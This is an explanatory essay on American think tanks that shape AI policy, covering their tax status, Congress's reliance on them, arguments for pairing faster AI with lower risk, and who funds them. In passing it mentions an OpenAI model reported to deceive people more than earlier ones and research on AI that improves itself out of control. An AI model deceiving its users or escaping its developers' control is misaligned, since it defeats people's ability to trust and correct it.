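# Think tanks that promote AI and seek to limit its risks: how they work and how they shape policy

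## What these think tanks are and why legislators use them

A think tank is an organisation outside government that researches public policy and tries to get its proposals adopted. Those that work on artificial intelligence (AI) publish reports, brief legislators' staff, draft bills, advise government agencies and train people who go on to government jobs. Some want AI to develop with as few restrictions as possible, while others want governments to slow it or halt parts of it. A number in between have a dual mandate to speed the development or use of AI and to reduce its risks.

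The Information has reported that a new wave of think tanks in Washington, with direct ties to the technology industry through funding and board members, now competes with older institutions such as the Heritage Foundation and the Brookings Institution. People disagree about how much these organisations change policy and how much their donors influence them. Both questions depend partly on what a think tank may legally do and why legislators listen to it.

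### Think tanks and their neighbours

The political scientist Andrew Rich, in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), strictly defines a think tank as an independent, non-profit organization that represents no particular interest and relies mainly on expertise and ideas to win support and influence policy. A lobbying firm doesn't qualify because it argues for whoever hires it, nor does a trade association, because it speaks for its member companies. A campaign group may publish research too, but its influence comes from the size of its membership. Rich's example is the AARP, the American association for older people, which has a policy institute but also millions of members who vote.

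A think tank has no such voters behind it. Its standing depends on whether people believe its research, so a well-founded charge of bias can seriously damage it. Rich finds that this is why even openly ideological think tanks try to look independent of any narrow group of backers.

He also leaves out university research centres. Academics earn promotion by contributing to scholarly debates, and journal editors have little interest in the bills currently before a committee. This boundary is hard to apply in AI policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), one of the better-known organisations in the field, is part of Georgetown University. The Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, is also affiliated with a university, according to the University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*. The number of think tanks depends heavily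 on the definition. Rich began with a directory of 1,212 American organisations in 1996 and accepted 306 as think tanks. A library guide from Furman University quotes a reference work that puts the number at just over 300 on a strict definition and cites 1,816 on a loose one.

Think tanks have also moved closer to campaigning. In an interview published as *How think tanks drive polarization and policy* (Grossmann, 2024), the political scientist E. J. Fagan describes the founding of the Heritage Foundation. In the early 1970s the American Enterprise Institute, then the leading conservative think tank, published a book against subsidies for supersonic airliners about a week after Congress had voted on them. Two annoyed congressional aides asked its president why he had not released it earlier, and he replied that he had not been trying to influence the vote. The aides helped to found Heritage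 in 1973 to influence votes, with fast research timed to decisions and staff who carried it to Congress. Fagan says most later think tanks copied this model. At one where he used to work, three people did research, two lobbied on it and two handled publicity.

### What the tax code allows

Most American think tanks are 501(c)(3) organisations, named after a paragraph of the federal tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the organisation may not take part in election campaigns, and lobbying may be only a limited part of its work. A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" organisation may lobby without limit, and the IRS (the federal tax agency) confirms that lobbying can be its only activity. It may also take part in campaigns, as long as they are not its main business. Its donors get no charitable deduction. Trade associations, under 501(c)(6), have similar freedom to lobby.

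*Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, explains what counts as lobbying. Lobbying includes contacting legislators to support or oppose legislation, and appealing to the public to press them. It also seems to include campaigning for or against a nominee whom the Senate must confirm. Testimony at a committee's official request and contact with executive agencies about anything other than legislation generally don't count, and nonpartisan research may not either. A think tank can therefore advise the agencies that test AI models or control chip exports extensively without using up its lobbying allowance, but urging a senator to introduce a bill it has written would count as lobbying.

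A 501(c)(3) can choose to have a numerical limit on its lobbying spending. Under the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, an organisation that spends between $1.5 million and $17 million a year on its exempt purposes may spend $225,000 on lobbying, plus 5% of the amount above $1.5 million. A think tank that spends $5 million may therefore use $400,000, or 8%, for lobbying. The allowance is capped at $1 million, so one that spends $50 million may use only 2%. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to appeals to the public. An organisation that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and it can lose its tax exemption if it regularly overspends.

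Chung cites an estimate that fewer than 2% of eligible charities have taken up the offer. The rest must follow a vaguer rule, that lobbying be "no substantial part" of their activities. Courts have accepted lobbying that makes up between 5% and 20% of spending, but they also weigh how much time it takes and how central it is to the organisation's purpose.

The usual way round the limit on lobbying is to run two organisations. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could refuse to subsidise a charity's lobbying, since the charity could still lobby through a separate 501(c)(4). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a technology think tank with roots in Silicon Valley, does research and education as a 501(c)(3), while a sister organisation, FAI Action, does the lobbying.

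### Why Congress looks outside for expertise

In Transformer's mid-2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, FAI's director of AI policy, Samuel Hammond, describes congressional aides who come to him with only the instruction that their boss wants to do something on AI. Hammond has an interest in telling this story because FAI runs a fellowship that trains such aides, but the staffing figures support his account.

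A member of the House of Representatives may employ 18 permanent staff. Petersen (2023), in *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*, counted an average of about 15, of whom only eight or so worked in Washington. Those eight answer the phones, handle the press, run the diary and cover every subject on which the member votes. Committees are where Congress has traditionally kept its specialists, and they have shrunk much more. House committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995, a drop of 35% in one year, and stood at 1,170 in 2023. (Petersen took his numbers from House telephone directories, so they are approximate.)

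Offices also aren't training many replacements. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Awan used House pay records to track the junior posts where congressional careers usually begin, and found that their number fell from about 1,883 in 2016 to 1,574 in 2025. Interns and other temporary staff now supply 19% of the House's working capacity, nearly as much as the staff who work on legislation. Only 13% of interns since 2009 have stayed or come back.

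Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 as its own source of technical advice, at a time when members worried about depending on the executive branch for it. The office produced roughly 750 assessments, background papers and other publications, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress cut off its funding in 1995, during a drive to shrink government. Many people had admired its reports as balanced and thorough, but critics thought that they took too long for the pace of lawmaking, that some were biased, and that other bodies could do the same work.

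The law that established the OTA is still in force, so Congress could reopen the office by funding it, but it has not. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. The Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need* reports that 34 representatives asked for the same sum in 2025. That is well below the $22 million a year the office cost when it closed, and Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, told Transformer that a modern equivalent would need closer to $100 million.

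The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has a science and technology team that serves as a partial substitute. The team was set up in 2019 and has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing". He and Graves have both argued for rebuilding something like the OTA, even though a well-staffed one would presumably leave think tanks with less to do.

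Legislators can also get advice from companies, but companies have a stake in what legislators decide. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $6 million. Hammond points out that Nvidia has plenty of people who understand chips but makes its money selling them. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024 and found that technology companies supplied the largest group of witnesses. She argues that senators picked up the industry's assumptions, including that nobody can stop AI's development, and often dropped the qualifications that the companies' own witnesses had attached. Her study shows that senators and executives used the same language, but it can't show who persuaded whom, and some senators may already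 have held those views. Congress also heard from outside the companies when Helen Toner of CSET testified.

American parties add to the demand for think tanks because they need services that parties elsewhere get from their own policy institutes. In many democracies, Fagan explains, a party has an institute, often publicly funded, that develops and argues for its positions and employs its experts while it is out of power. American parties do not control the think tanks that provide these services. Private donors fund the think tanks, which act as "surrogate staff" for politicians while trying to change what those politicians want. Fagan's main example is health care. In the late 1980s, Heritage developed a plan that would require everyone to buy health insurance. Democrats used the same framework for their 2010 reform, which Heritage opposed. When the bill seemed unlikely to pass, staff at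 the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, some of them hired from Congress's own research offices, wrote a memo on how to pass it by another procedure. Fagan studied four think tanks, each closely aligned with a party. Many AI think tanks court both parties, so his findings about polarisation may not apply to them, though they do much the same work.

### The terms of the AI debate

Most arguments in AI policy concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train them on large numbers of specialised chips. The US government uses export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods abroad, to keep the best chips and the machines that make them out of certain countries, especially China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the US government body that tests AI models.

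Congress has been slower than the states to pass AI laws. By mid-2026, legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills that year, according to Transformer. This has led to a long fight over preemption, where a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same matter. Floor preemption is a milder form that sets a national minimum and leaves stricter state laws in place. Another proposal is a learning period, or moratorium, which would bar states from making or enforcing certain AI laws for a fixed number of years.

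Legislators often publish a discussion draft, which is bill text released for comment before they formally introduce it. Think tanks can then propose changes before the wording is settled. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a bill on frontier models that runs to nearly 270 pages. Few offices with eight staff in Washington could probably read it closely without help.

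A request for information is a public call by an agency or committee for written advice. The government issued one in early 2025 for its AI Action Plan, and the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025), a Washington think tank, replied with proposals in six areas, from open-source AI to the immigration of skilled researchers. One proposal was for "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and energy supply for data centres drawing at least five gigawatts. In exchange, the companies would have to protect their models against theft and sabotage by foreign states. IFP argued that a company that pays for that much security on its own falls behind rivals that do not. Like the Abundance Institute's reply, IFP's carried a notice that the government could reuse its contents without attribution, which is convenient for officials but makes it harder to trace where an idea came from.

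### From fastest development to strictest limits

The order below runs from organisations that most want AI to develop quickly to those that want the strictest limits. It is a rough judgement, and adjacent organisations could reasonably be swapped.

- The Abundance Institute (2025) gives its purpose as "creating the cultural and policy environment necessary for emerging technologies to grow".
- The R Street Institute states its mission, in the R Street Institute's *About R Street*, as support for "free markets and limited, effective government".
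- FAI speaks of an optimistic future and of "aligning technology with human ends".
- IFP works to "accelerate and shape the direction of scientific, technological, and industrial progress".
- Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants lawmakers to "advance, protect, and implement" AI, in the words of its adviser Mike Sexton, in *An AI Agenda for a New Era*.
- The Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945, tries to bring scientific knowledge into government.
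- The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) develops national security and defence policy, with AI as one of its subjects.
- RAND, a much larger and older institution with a long record of defence research, aims to improve policy through research and analysis.
- CSET gives decision-makers analysis of what new technologies mean for security.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4), lobbies for safeguards on AI and describes itself as an advocate for the public interest.
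- The AI Now Institute studies the power that AI gives to large technology companies and looks for ways to reduce it.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, supports shutting down the data centres that train it.

IFP and Third Way most clearly aim both to promote AI and to limit its risks. In the memo, Sexton calls for looser permitting for energy projects and opposes licensing regimes for AI, but also asks for more money and coordination for the agencies that would defend critical infrastructure against rogue AI. FAI fits this group less clearly. Its statement of purpose is almost all about promoting technology, and it generally takes no positions as an institution, so any concern with risk has to come from individual staff. The Federation of American Scientists and CNAS also work on both aims.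 RAND and CSET mostly study risks and policy choices without any commitment to faster AI, and Sexton counts CSET among the think tanks focused on risk. The Abundance Institute and R Street lean towards faster AI development, and the last three on the list lean towards restricting it.

Placing these think tanks on a single line from lenient to strict is misleading in several places, starting at the strict end. MIRI is concerned with human extinction, while AI Now is concerned with harm that people already suffer and the companies that profit from it, so a law that satisfied one could fail to satisfy the other. Leach, whose sympathies are closer to AI Now's, complains that talk of AI's enormous future benefits draws attention away from discrimination, scams and pollution.

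Concerns about work do not fit on the line either. Leach recounts how University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester around the 1950s. It worked well, and an estimated 32,000 people lost their jobs. Farm workers sued the university, objecting that public money had paid for a machine whose gains went to a few private businesses. Many people dismissed them as enemies of progress. Someone who wants AI to advance quickly and safely can still make the same objection to it. Third Way proposes retraining displaced workers, which would not have addressed the farm workers' complaint.

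IFP wants better enforcement of export controls on China and faster construction of American data centres, and it gives national security as a reason for both. This combination is hard to place on a line from speed to limits, because export controls are restrictions and supporting them would put IFP near the strict end. Nvidia has good reason to want AI to grow, but export controls conflict with its commercial interest in selling more chips abroad.

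## Why an organisation would want both faster AI and lower risk

AI covers many technologies, and an organisation can want some of them sooner and others later. Suppose AI will eventually help people both to design dangerous viruses and to detect new ones quickly. A country that gets the detection first is safer than one that gets it second, even if AI as a whole advances equally fast in both. Most of the case for a dual mandate rests on this point about order. IFP made it most fully in *Preparing for Launch*, the August 2025 foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of projects aimed mainly at the US government.

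### Why the order of inventions matters

IFP argues that companies build what they can sell, so some of AI's largest benefits may come late or never. A treatment that nobody can patent earns little, however many people it cures, and so does repeating published experiments to check their results. Public institutions also cause delays, and IFP complains of scientific data stuck on old government computers, slow drug approval, and researchers who spend almost half their time on grant paperwork.

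Companies also have too little reason to deal with some of the dangers. Coding agents that help programmers could search continuously for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and a model that speeds up medical research could help someone engineer a biological weapon. A developer has some reason to prevent such misuse, but would bear only a small part of the harm from an epidemic. IFP estimates that technical research on misuse and misalignment (AI systems acting against their makers' intentions) accounts for around 2% of AI papers and roughly $100 million a year in spending.

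This argument justifies public effort only if the order of inventions can be changed. IFP argues that it can, because what people build early affects what they can build later. AI is especially sensitive to starting conditions such as data. For example, it improves quickly at protein design partly because there is so much data to learn from. A government that collected the right data could therefore help a protective use of AI arrive before a dangerous one.

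IFP's precedents include the Human Genome Project, which helped prevent broad patents on gene sequences by putting them in the public domain, and Operation Warp Speed, which helped produce a Covid vaccine in nine months. In both cases, officials could name the goal at the start. IFP accepts that AI has far more uses, and choosing which to speed up requires predictions. The same essay describes how badly experts have predicted technology before, including their forecasts of cheap nuclear power.

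### IFP's four principles

One of IFP's four principles for choosing is to take advantage of AI's uneven progress, or "jagged frontier". AI improves fastest where it has plenty of data and where people can quickly check its answers and put the results to use. Much of programming meets these conditions, while particle physics depends on slow and expensive experiments.

This unevenness affects how to defend against misuse. In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find holes, and can patch software quickly, so IFP thinks speeding up defence may be enough. Defence is harder in parts of biology. The worst pandemics could spread faster than anyone could deploy vaccines or systems that disinfect the air, so IFP also wants restrictions there, under which companies that make DNA to order would screen the sequences and check their customers.

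Closely tracking the most advanced AI could also give governments an "adaptation buffer", time to prepare between the first sign of a new ability and its general availability. Sometimes it is best to spend that time waiting. In 2025 IFP judged that mathematically proving the security of all software in critical infrastructure would be hugely expensive, but that AI could suddenly make it affordable. It advised the government to measure progress and, in the meantime, fix its slow purchasing of software.

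The second principle is to count the harm from stalled progress. IFP cites the grant-maker Jacob Trefethen's list of missing medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and for tuberculosis in adults, that together would save around 3.6 million lives a year. The third is to redesign how science works. AI-driven research needs computing power and engineers that universities often lack, so IFP wants more block grants to organisations and fewer small grants to individual professors.

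The last principle is to adapt to uncertainty while trying to reduce it, mostly through better measurement of what AI can do. IFP also concludes that, since nobody can be sure which opportunities and dangers will matter most, an agenda should combine several goals and attract several groups of supporters, as the CHIPS and Science Act did with chip supply and basic research. This argument for a dual mandate has more to do with winning votes than with technology.

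*The Launch Sequence* applies the principles in 16 proposals, nine to speed up science and seven to strengthen security. IFP has since called for more ideas. It accepts only projects that address a market failure or a gap in policy, and it has added a third category, adapting institutions. IFP says that one of the original proposals, for a new way of funding large AI-driven research, inspired a billion-dollar programme at the National Science Foundation. Another proposal's author won grants to explore founding a non-profit that would remove a common type of security flaw from open-source code.

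### Differential technology development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying idea "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper on threats to human survival. Many people now call it "differential technology development". It means developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Bostrom proposed both slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones.

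IFP mostly adopts the second half. It also borrows from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, whose 2023 essay "My techno-optimism" proposed a broad programme of defensive research that would avoid giving control to a central authority. IFP criticises Bostrom's original idea for considering the risks of new technology but not its benefits. This is a little unfair, since his wording covered beneficial technologies in general, but it explains why IFP's agenda includes malaria vaccines even though they do nothing about AI.

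It is often hard to tell which technologies are protective. The blog post *Beyond Defensive Technology* gives the example of an anti-missile missile, which may not differ much from a missile. Similarly, a program that finds software flaws protects whoever runs it first and is able to fix them. The policy question is then who gets the program and whether they use it. Some AI companies have begun giving vetted defenders access to their strongest cyber models. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy welcomes these schemes in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, but finds that access alone does not get defences installed.

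### Other routes to the same position

In *Developing an AI Action Plan* (2025), FAI opposes unnecessary rules on AI development but would require the makers of a few models to report to the federal government. Officials and companies would first agree on tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers would have to report only if their model significantly beat the best existing results. FAI reasons that cheap, freely downloadable models will later do what frontier models do today, so disclosure gives officials a warning without delaying a release.

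A warning reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, and a duty to report would not oblige the developer to fix anything. *Be It Enacted*, a draft law by the FAI fellow Dean Ball, has the same limit. It would require developers of widely used models to tell the public how they want those models to behave, but would set no standard for what they say. FAI also wants a stronger government. In *Updates from the AI Team*, Drayson reports that an FAI colleague has argued for federal funding for both data-centre construction and CAISI, the government's testing body.

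Another argument, from FAI's Samuel Hammond, is that wide adoption of AI is itself a defence. In *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023), he told a House subcommittee that AI and public institutions are in an arms race. Hackers with AI will overwhelm agencies without it, but people using AI for legal purposes may overwhelm them too. AI agents could file requests for public records faster than an agency can answer them, and AI lawyers could flood the courts. The Food and Drug Administration approves around 50 new drug molecules a year and could not cope with 5,000. Hammond concluded that government must adopt AI aggressively, and he also supported reporting rules for the largest models.

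Hammond offered plausible examples as evidence, but could not yet point to an agency that had failed in this way. He does distinguish between developing AI faster and using it faster. In an interview for the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, he said he would like stricter oversight of the companies building the most powerful AI, and old regulations cleared out in most other sectors. He thinks laws on health care, finance and education slow the spread of AI more than AI laws do, so he considers the proposed learning period for state AI laws misdirected. His hosts worried about putting poorly understood systems into central parts of government. He favoured letting officials experiment through pilot programmes, and agreed that a government that buys too early can get stuck with an inferior product.

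Third Way supports both goals because it rejects two extremes. Sexton calls regulation meant to slow AI "a fool's errand", because China would carry on, and he thinks it reckless to assume that technology helps society automatically. He proposes a three-part agenda instead. "Advance" covers research funding, energy and skilled immigration. "Protect" includes stronger public agencies and a right to contest AI decisions where bias could undermine people's civil rights, as with loans. "Implement" means using AI in schools, medicine and other services. But there are other options between the two extremes. A government could, for instance, leave most AI alone and delay only models with a particular dangerous ability.

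### A two-column test

The arguments are easier to judge one proposal at a time. The entries below are judgements, since nobody has measured either column.

| Proposal | Speed gained | Risk reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen detection | Little for AI in general, though one useful application arrives sooner | Earlier warning of outbreaks, natural or engineered |
| Research on AI reliability | Wider use where failures and distrust hold it back | Fewer failures and better knowledge of what models can do |
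| Faster permits for data centres | A lot: more computing power, sooner | None alone; some if permits come with security conditions |
| A licence for frontier models | Negative, because developers wait for permission | Possibly a lot, if regulators can recognise a dangerous model |

The pathogen proposal in *The Launch Sequence* relies on metagenomics, the sequencing of all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage, so that a laboratory can detect germs it was not looking for. The project would generate the data that AI needs to do this reliably, and would be worth having even if AI never helped anyone make a weapon. Organisations that favour tighter rules also want such defences. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) named biology and cyber attacks as the most plausible sources of catastrophe from AI over the following four years. The proposal barely speeds up AI, and it fits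 a dual mandate mainly because no developer would have to wait for it.

Reliability research more plausibly serves both aims. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, cites polling in which 32% of Americans trust AI. Companies will fix the faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. They have less reason to study the ways in which many AI agents might fail together, when it is unclear who would be liable. Kraprayoon proposes a joint research programme for government, companies and universities, and a fellowship costing around $40 million a year. IFP adds that unreliable models are delaying military use.

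Even research that serves both goals has drawbacks. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could start by redirecting 5–10% of their existing AI research money, which would leave less for other projects. A model that follows instructions more reliably is also more useful to someone with bad intentions.

Faster data-centre permits would speed up AI with or without security conditions, but would lower risk only with them. IFP's Special Compute Zones would tie quick permits to better security. IFP reported in March 2025 that no AI training data centre could withstand even routine attacks from the most capable state hackers. FAI asked for zones of the same name that month without security conditions, and Third Way's call for looser permitting includes none either.

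Even IFP's conditions don't restrict how the models' owners or paying customers use them, and the extra computing power brings the next, more capable model sooner. Anyone who supports faster permits has to decide that the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

A licence requirement forces the plainest choice between speed and safety, because a developer would need the government's permission before training or releasing a frontier model. IFP considers licences based on the amount of computing used in training too brittle, and Third Way thinks they would protect established companies from newcomers. Hammond noted in his testimony that dangerous abilities do not necessarily follow the amount of computing, yet he accepted a computing threshold for reporting. The two positions are consistent, because a badly placed threshold does less damage if it only triggers a report than if it blocks a product.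 The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that governments can use control over access to advanced models as political leverage over companies and other countries. Unlike the other three proposals, though, a licence requirement can stop a model when the defences are not ready.

Several schemes fall between disclosure and a licence. The Federation of American Scientists describes the current federal approach as voluntary, with a classified government assessment of frontier models under Executive Order 14409. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government oversees, in return for protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) wants binding standards, examinations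 with the government as a backstop, and quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their own research. Ball's scheme requires less of developers and gives up some legal pressure on them, so it does more to speed up AI and probably less to lower risk.

### Objections from both sides

Free-market critics object that safety rules entrench large firms. The R Street Institute's *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (2025) quotes the line that "paperwork favors the powerful". A legal bill that a large company would hardly notice could put a small one out of business. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) adds that the burden grows with each added set of rules. A May 2026 Washington Examiner article predicted that if the government abandoned its light-touch approach, it would impose harsher rules as models grew more powerful.

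Supporters of a dual mandate can answer that a narrow rule would not burden small firms. Under FAI's disclosure proposal, a start-up would have to report only if its model significantly outperformed the best in the world on a dangerous ability. This answer works less well for rules that cover every business using AI, which Thierer criticises at most length. On frontier models, he is closer to FAI than his tone suggests. He wants Congress to override state rules, but he also wants CAISI to oversee the safety of these models and would let Congress give it more authority and money.

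The other half of the mandate also has free-market critics. In *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance*, McGarry (2026) objects to an obsession with safety, but also to subsidies, because he expects AI to succeed without federal help. He was discussing grants for small businesses to adopt AI, and his objection is reasonable there because businesses can judge for themselves whether a tool pays. It is weaker against public funding to monitor sewage for new viruses, since monitoring benefits everyone but has few obvious customers.

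Safety advocates worry that faster AI would leave defenders too little time to respond. *The Dual Use Gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better defenders do not necessarily cancel out better attackers, because defenders also need access to the technology, skilled people and enough time. As a hypothetical example, suppose a dangerous ability will reach attackers in 36 months. The defence needs 12 months of design, which AI can speed up, and 24 months of approval and installation, which it cannot, so it is ready just in time. If AI advances twice as fast, attackers have the ability after 18 months but the defence takes 30, leaving everyone exposed for a year. To close the gap, the government would have to halve the time for approval and installation too.

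This is why IFP pays so much attention to procurement and other slow public processes. It also argues that society needs defences because dangerous abilities will spread quickly whatever safety researchers do. That is a good reason to build defences faster, but it doesn't justify building frontier models faster, for which the think tanks cite competition with China. This position is slightly awkward, since IFP and FAI both support chip export controls to slow China down, and so accept that governments can affect the pace of AI development.

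The same disagreement came up in the interview on *The Narrow Path*. Co-host Aza Raskin argued that companies can make AI more powerful without understanding it better, so the race should be to strengthen society. Hammond replied that the biggest models had become easier to control. Raskin pointed to a recent OpenAI model that deceived people more than earlier ones, and Hammond thought such problems could be solved. Neither persuaded the other, but Raskin called for an "Apollo mission" to build up society's defences, which is close to what IFP proposes.

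Another objection to that agreement is that projects serving both aims let everyone avoid deciding whether to make developers hold back models. The people who endorsed *The Launch Sequence* include executives at Microsoft and Google DeepMind, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, Hammond, and a former chief economist of the Abundance Institute. They disagree about a great deal, but they could all support the collection partly because none of its 16 proposals would make a developer hold back a model. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and no law requires those commitments to be adequate.

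In IFP's defence, its projects would be useful whichever side is right about the pace of AI, and a government that measures models well is better placed to decide whether to stop one. IFP also proposes some restrictions, such as checks on DNA orders. But its examples of possible responses to an alarming test result are stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring sewage, and it does not suggest delaying the model.

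## Who pays, and what the money can change

A think tank that never asks developers to hold back a model may believe that delay would do harm, but it may also have donors who would dislike the request. Organisations that want strict limits face a similar suspicion, because some of their backers invested in an AI company that might cope with those limits better than its rivals. Outsiders rarely see the conversations in which a funder might have changed a think tank's conclusions, so most of the evidence concerns who paid, how much and on what terms.

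### Philanthropic money and its ties to Anthropic

Coefficient Giving began with money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that by October 2023 the organisation, then called Open Philanthropy, had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI. Some of its money reached think tanks indirectly. It gave Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, $2.7 million in 2022 to study AI governance, and Rethink Priorities later funded the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Open Philanthropy also gave money to CNAS and to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from AI.

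Many of these groups have roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how charity can do the most good and came to see AI as one of the greatest dangers. Other new groups had different backers. The entrepreneur Eric Gastfriend told Matsakis that he alone was funding Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the AI Policy Institute started with money from anonymous donors in technology and finance.

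The Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is a smaller funder. *Follow the Power*, a newsletter article by amuse on X that is hostile to the groups it describes, lists the fund's recommended grants for 2025. They include $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, $516,000 for the advocacy group Encode AI, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development.

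Both philanthropists also backed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Tallinn led its $124 million funding round in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) points out that Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the company's chief executive. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so any stake kept since 2021 would be worth many times its purchase price.

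Much larger totals for safety funding also circulate. The New York Post, citing a report from the Bull Moose Project, wrote that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the newspaper's account deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds work on global health and farm animals, so its donors' total giving would be a poor measure of AI policy funding. Even the report's narrower figure of $611 million combines gifts to election candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations.

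### OpenAI's 2026 grants

AI companies also fund policy research directly. In April 2026 OpenAI published a set of proposals, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, and invited others to test and challenge them. More than 400 people and organisations responded. On 17 August the company chose 14 projects, which will share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models (OpenAI, *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027.

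| Recipient | What the grant supports |
|---|---|
| American Enterprise Institute | Scenarios for AI's effects on jobs, with policies to match |
| Centre for European Policy Studies | A study of who gains from AI-driven productivity in Europe |
| European Centre for International Political Economy | Ways to spread ownership of productive assets and access to AI |
| Abundance Institute | A guide to how US states can expand electricity supply for data centres |
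| Progressive Policy Institute | Benefits tied to the person rather than the job, and insurance for declining occupations |
| Tax Foundation | Tax options if AI changes the balance between wages and profits |
| Windfall Trust | Working groups on AI economic policy in several regions |
| Instituto de Matemática Pura e Aplicada, Brazil | A study of what research institutions need to make good use of AI |
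| Hospital das Clínicas, University of São Paulo | Tests of a tool that organises clinical information for public hospitals |
| Institute for Security and Technology | Warning signs and responses for AI that improves itself out of control |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Ways to share information across borders on AI and biological risk |
| Council on Strategic Risks | Training in frontier AI safety for national security professionals |
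| Nanyang Technological University, Singapore | Simulations of how households would respond to government policies |
| Yonsei University, South Korea | Methods for judging how well the National Assembly oversees government |

In *OpenAI funds new think tank projects*, Chalfant (2026) described the American recipients as coming from across the political spectrum. The conservative American Enterprise Institute, for example, will run its project jointly with the liberal Urban Institute. This mix suggests that the grants were not meant to reward one party's allies.

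The range of subjects is narrower. Most of the projects assume rapid AI progress and look at how governments, workers or hospitals should adapt. None of the published summaries mentions a licence for frontier models, developers' liability for harm, or preemption of state laws. The Abundance Institute's project concerns the electricity that AI companies need. The Institute for Security and Technology's work on self-improving AI is an exception. It will set criteria for when developers and governments should step in, so it could produce advice that OpenAI finds inconvenient. The company says it wants recipients to question its assumptions, but whether they do will be easier to judge once they have published.

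The sums are modest. An equal split would give each project about $71,000 in cash, enough to pay perhaps one researcher for the six months.

### Investors, trade groups and governments

Technology investors also fund advocacy. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the American Innovators Network, which opposed New York's RAISE Act, a law that requires frontier AI developers to publish information about their safety protocols. Investors and their families can also sit on think tanks' boards. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules* (2026) revealed that Simone Coxe is on the board of the Searchlight Institute, a centre-left think tank in Washington that defends data-centre construction and favours lighter AI regulation. Her family's fortune comes largely from her husband's investments in Nvidia, a connection Searchlight had not disclosed. Her seat may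 give her influence over the think tank, but it doesn't establish that she shaped any of its papers.

Trade associations have non-profit arms that do some of the same work as think tanks. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, an offshoot of the Information Technology Industry Council, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that they met executives from companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The aides included senior counsels on the House subcommittee that oversees AI. Four days after they came home, the discussion draft of the Great American AI Act was released, and the trade association praised it. Such a long draft was probably almost finished by the time of the trip, so the trip is better evidence that the industry had access to the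 aides than that it influenced the text.

Governments also buy a lot of policy research. RAND, for example, runs research centres under contract to the US government. Such money frees a think tank from relying on companies but gives it a reason not to annoy the agency that renews the contract. Experts who advise the government may also have other interests. Matias (2026), reviewing Benjamin Wilson's history *Strange Stability*, recounts how experts at universities and think tanks during the Cold War advised the government and argued for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers. They gained money and influence from all three roles.

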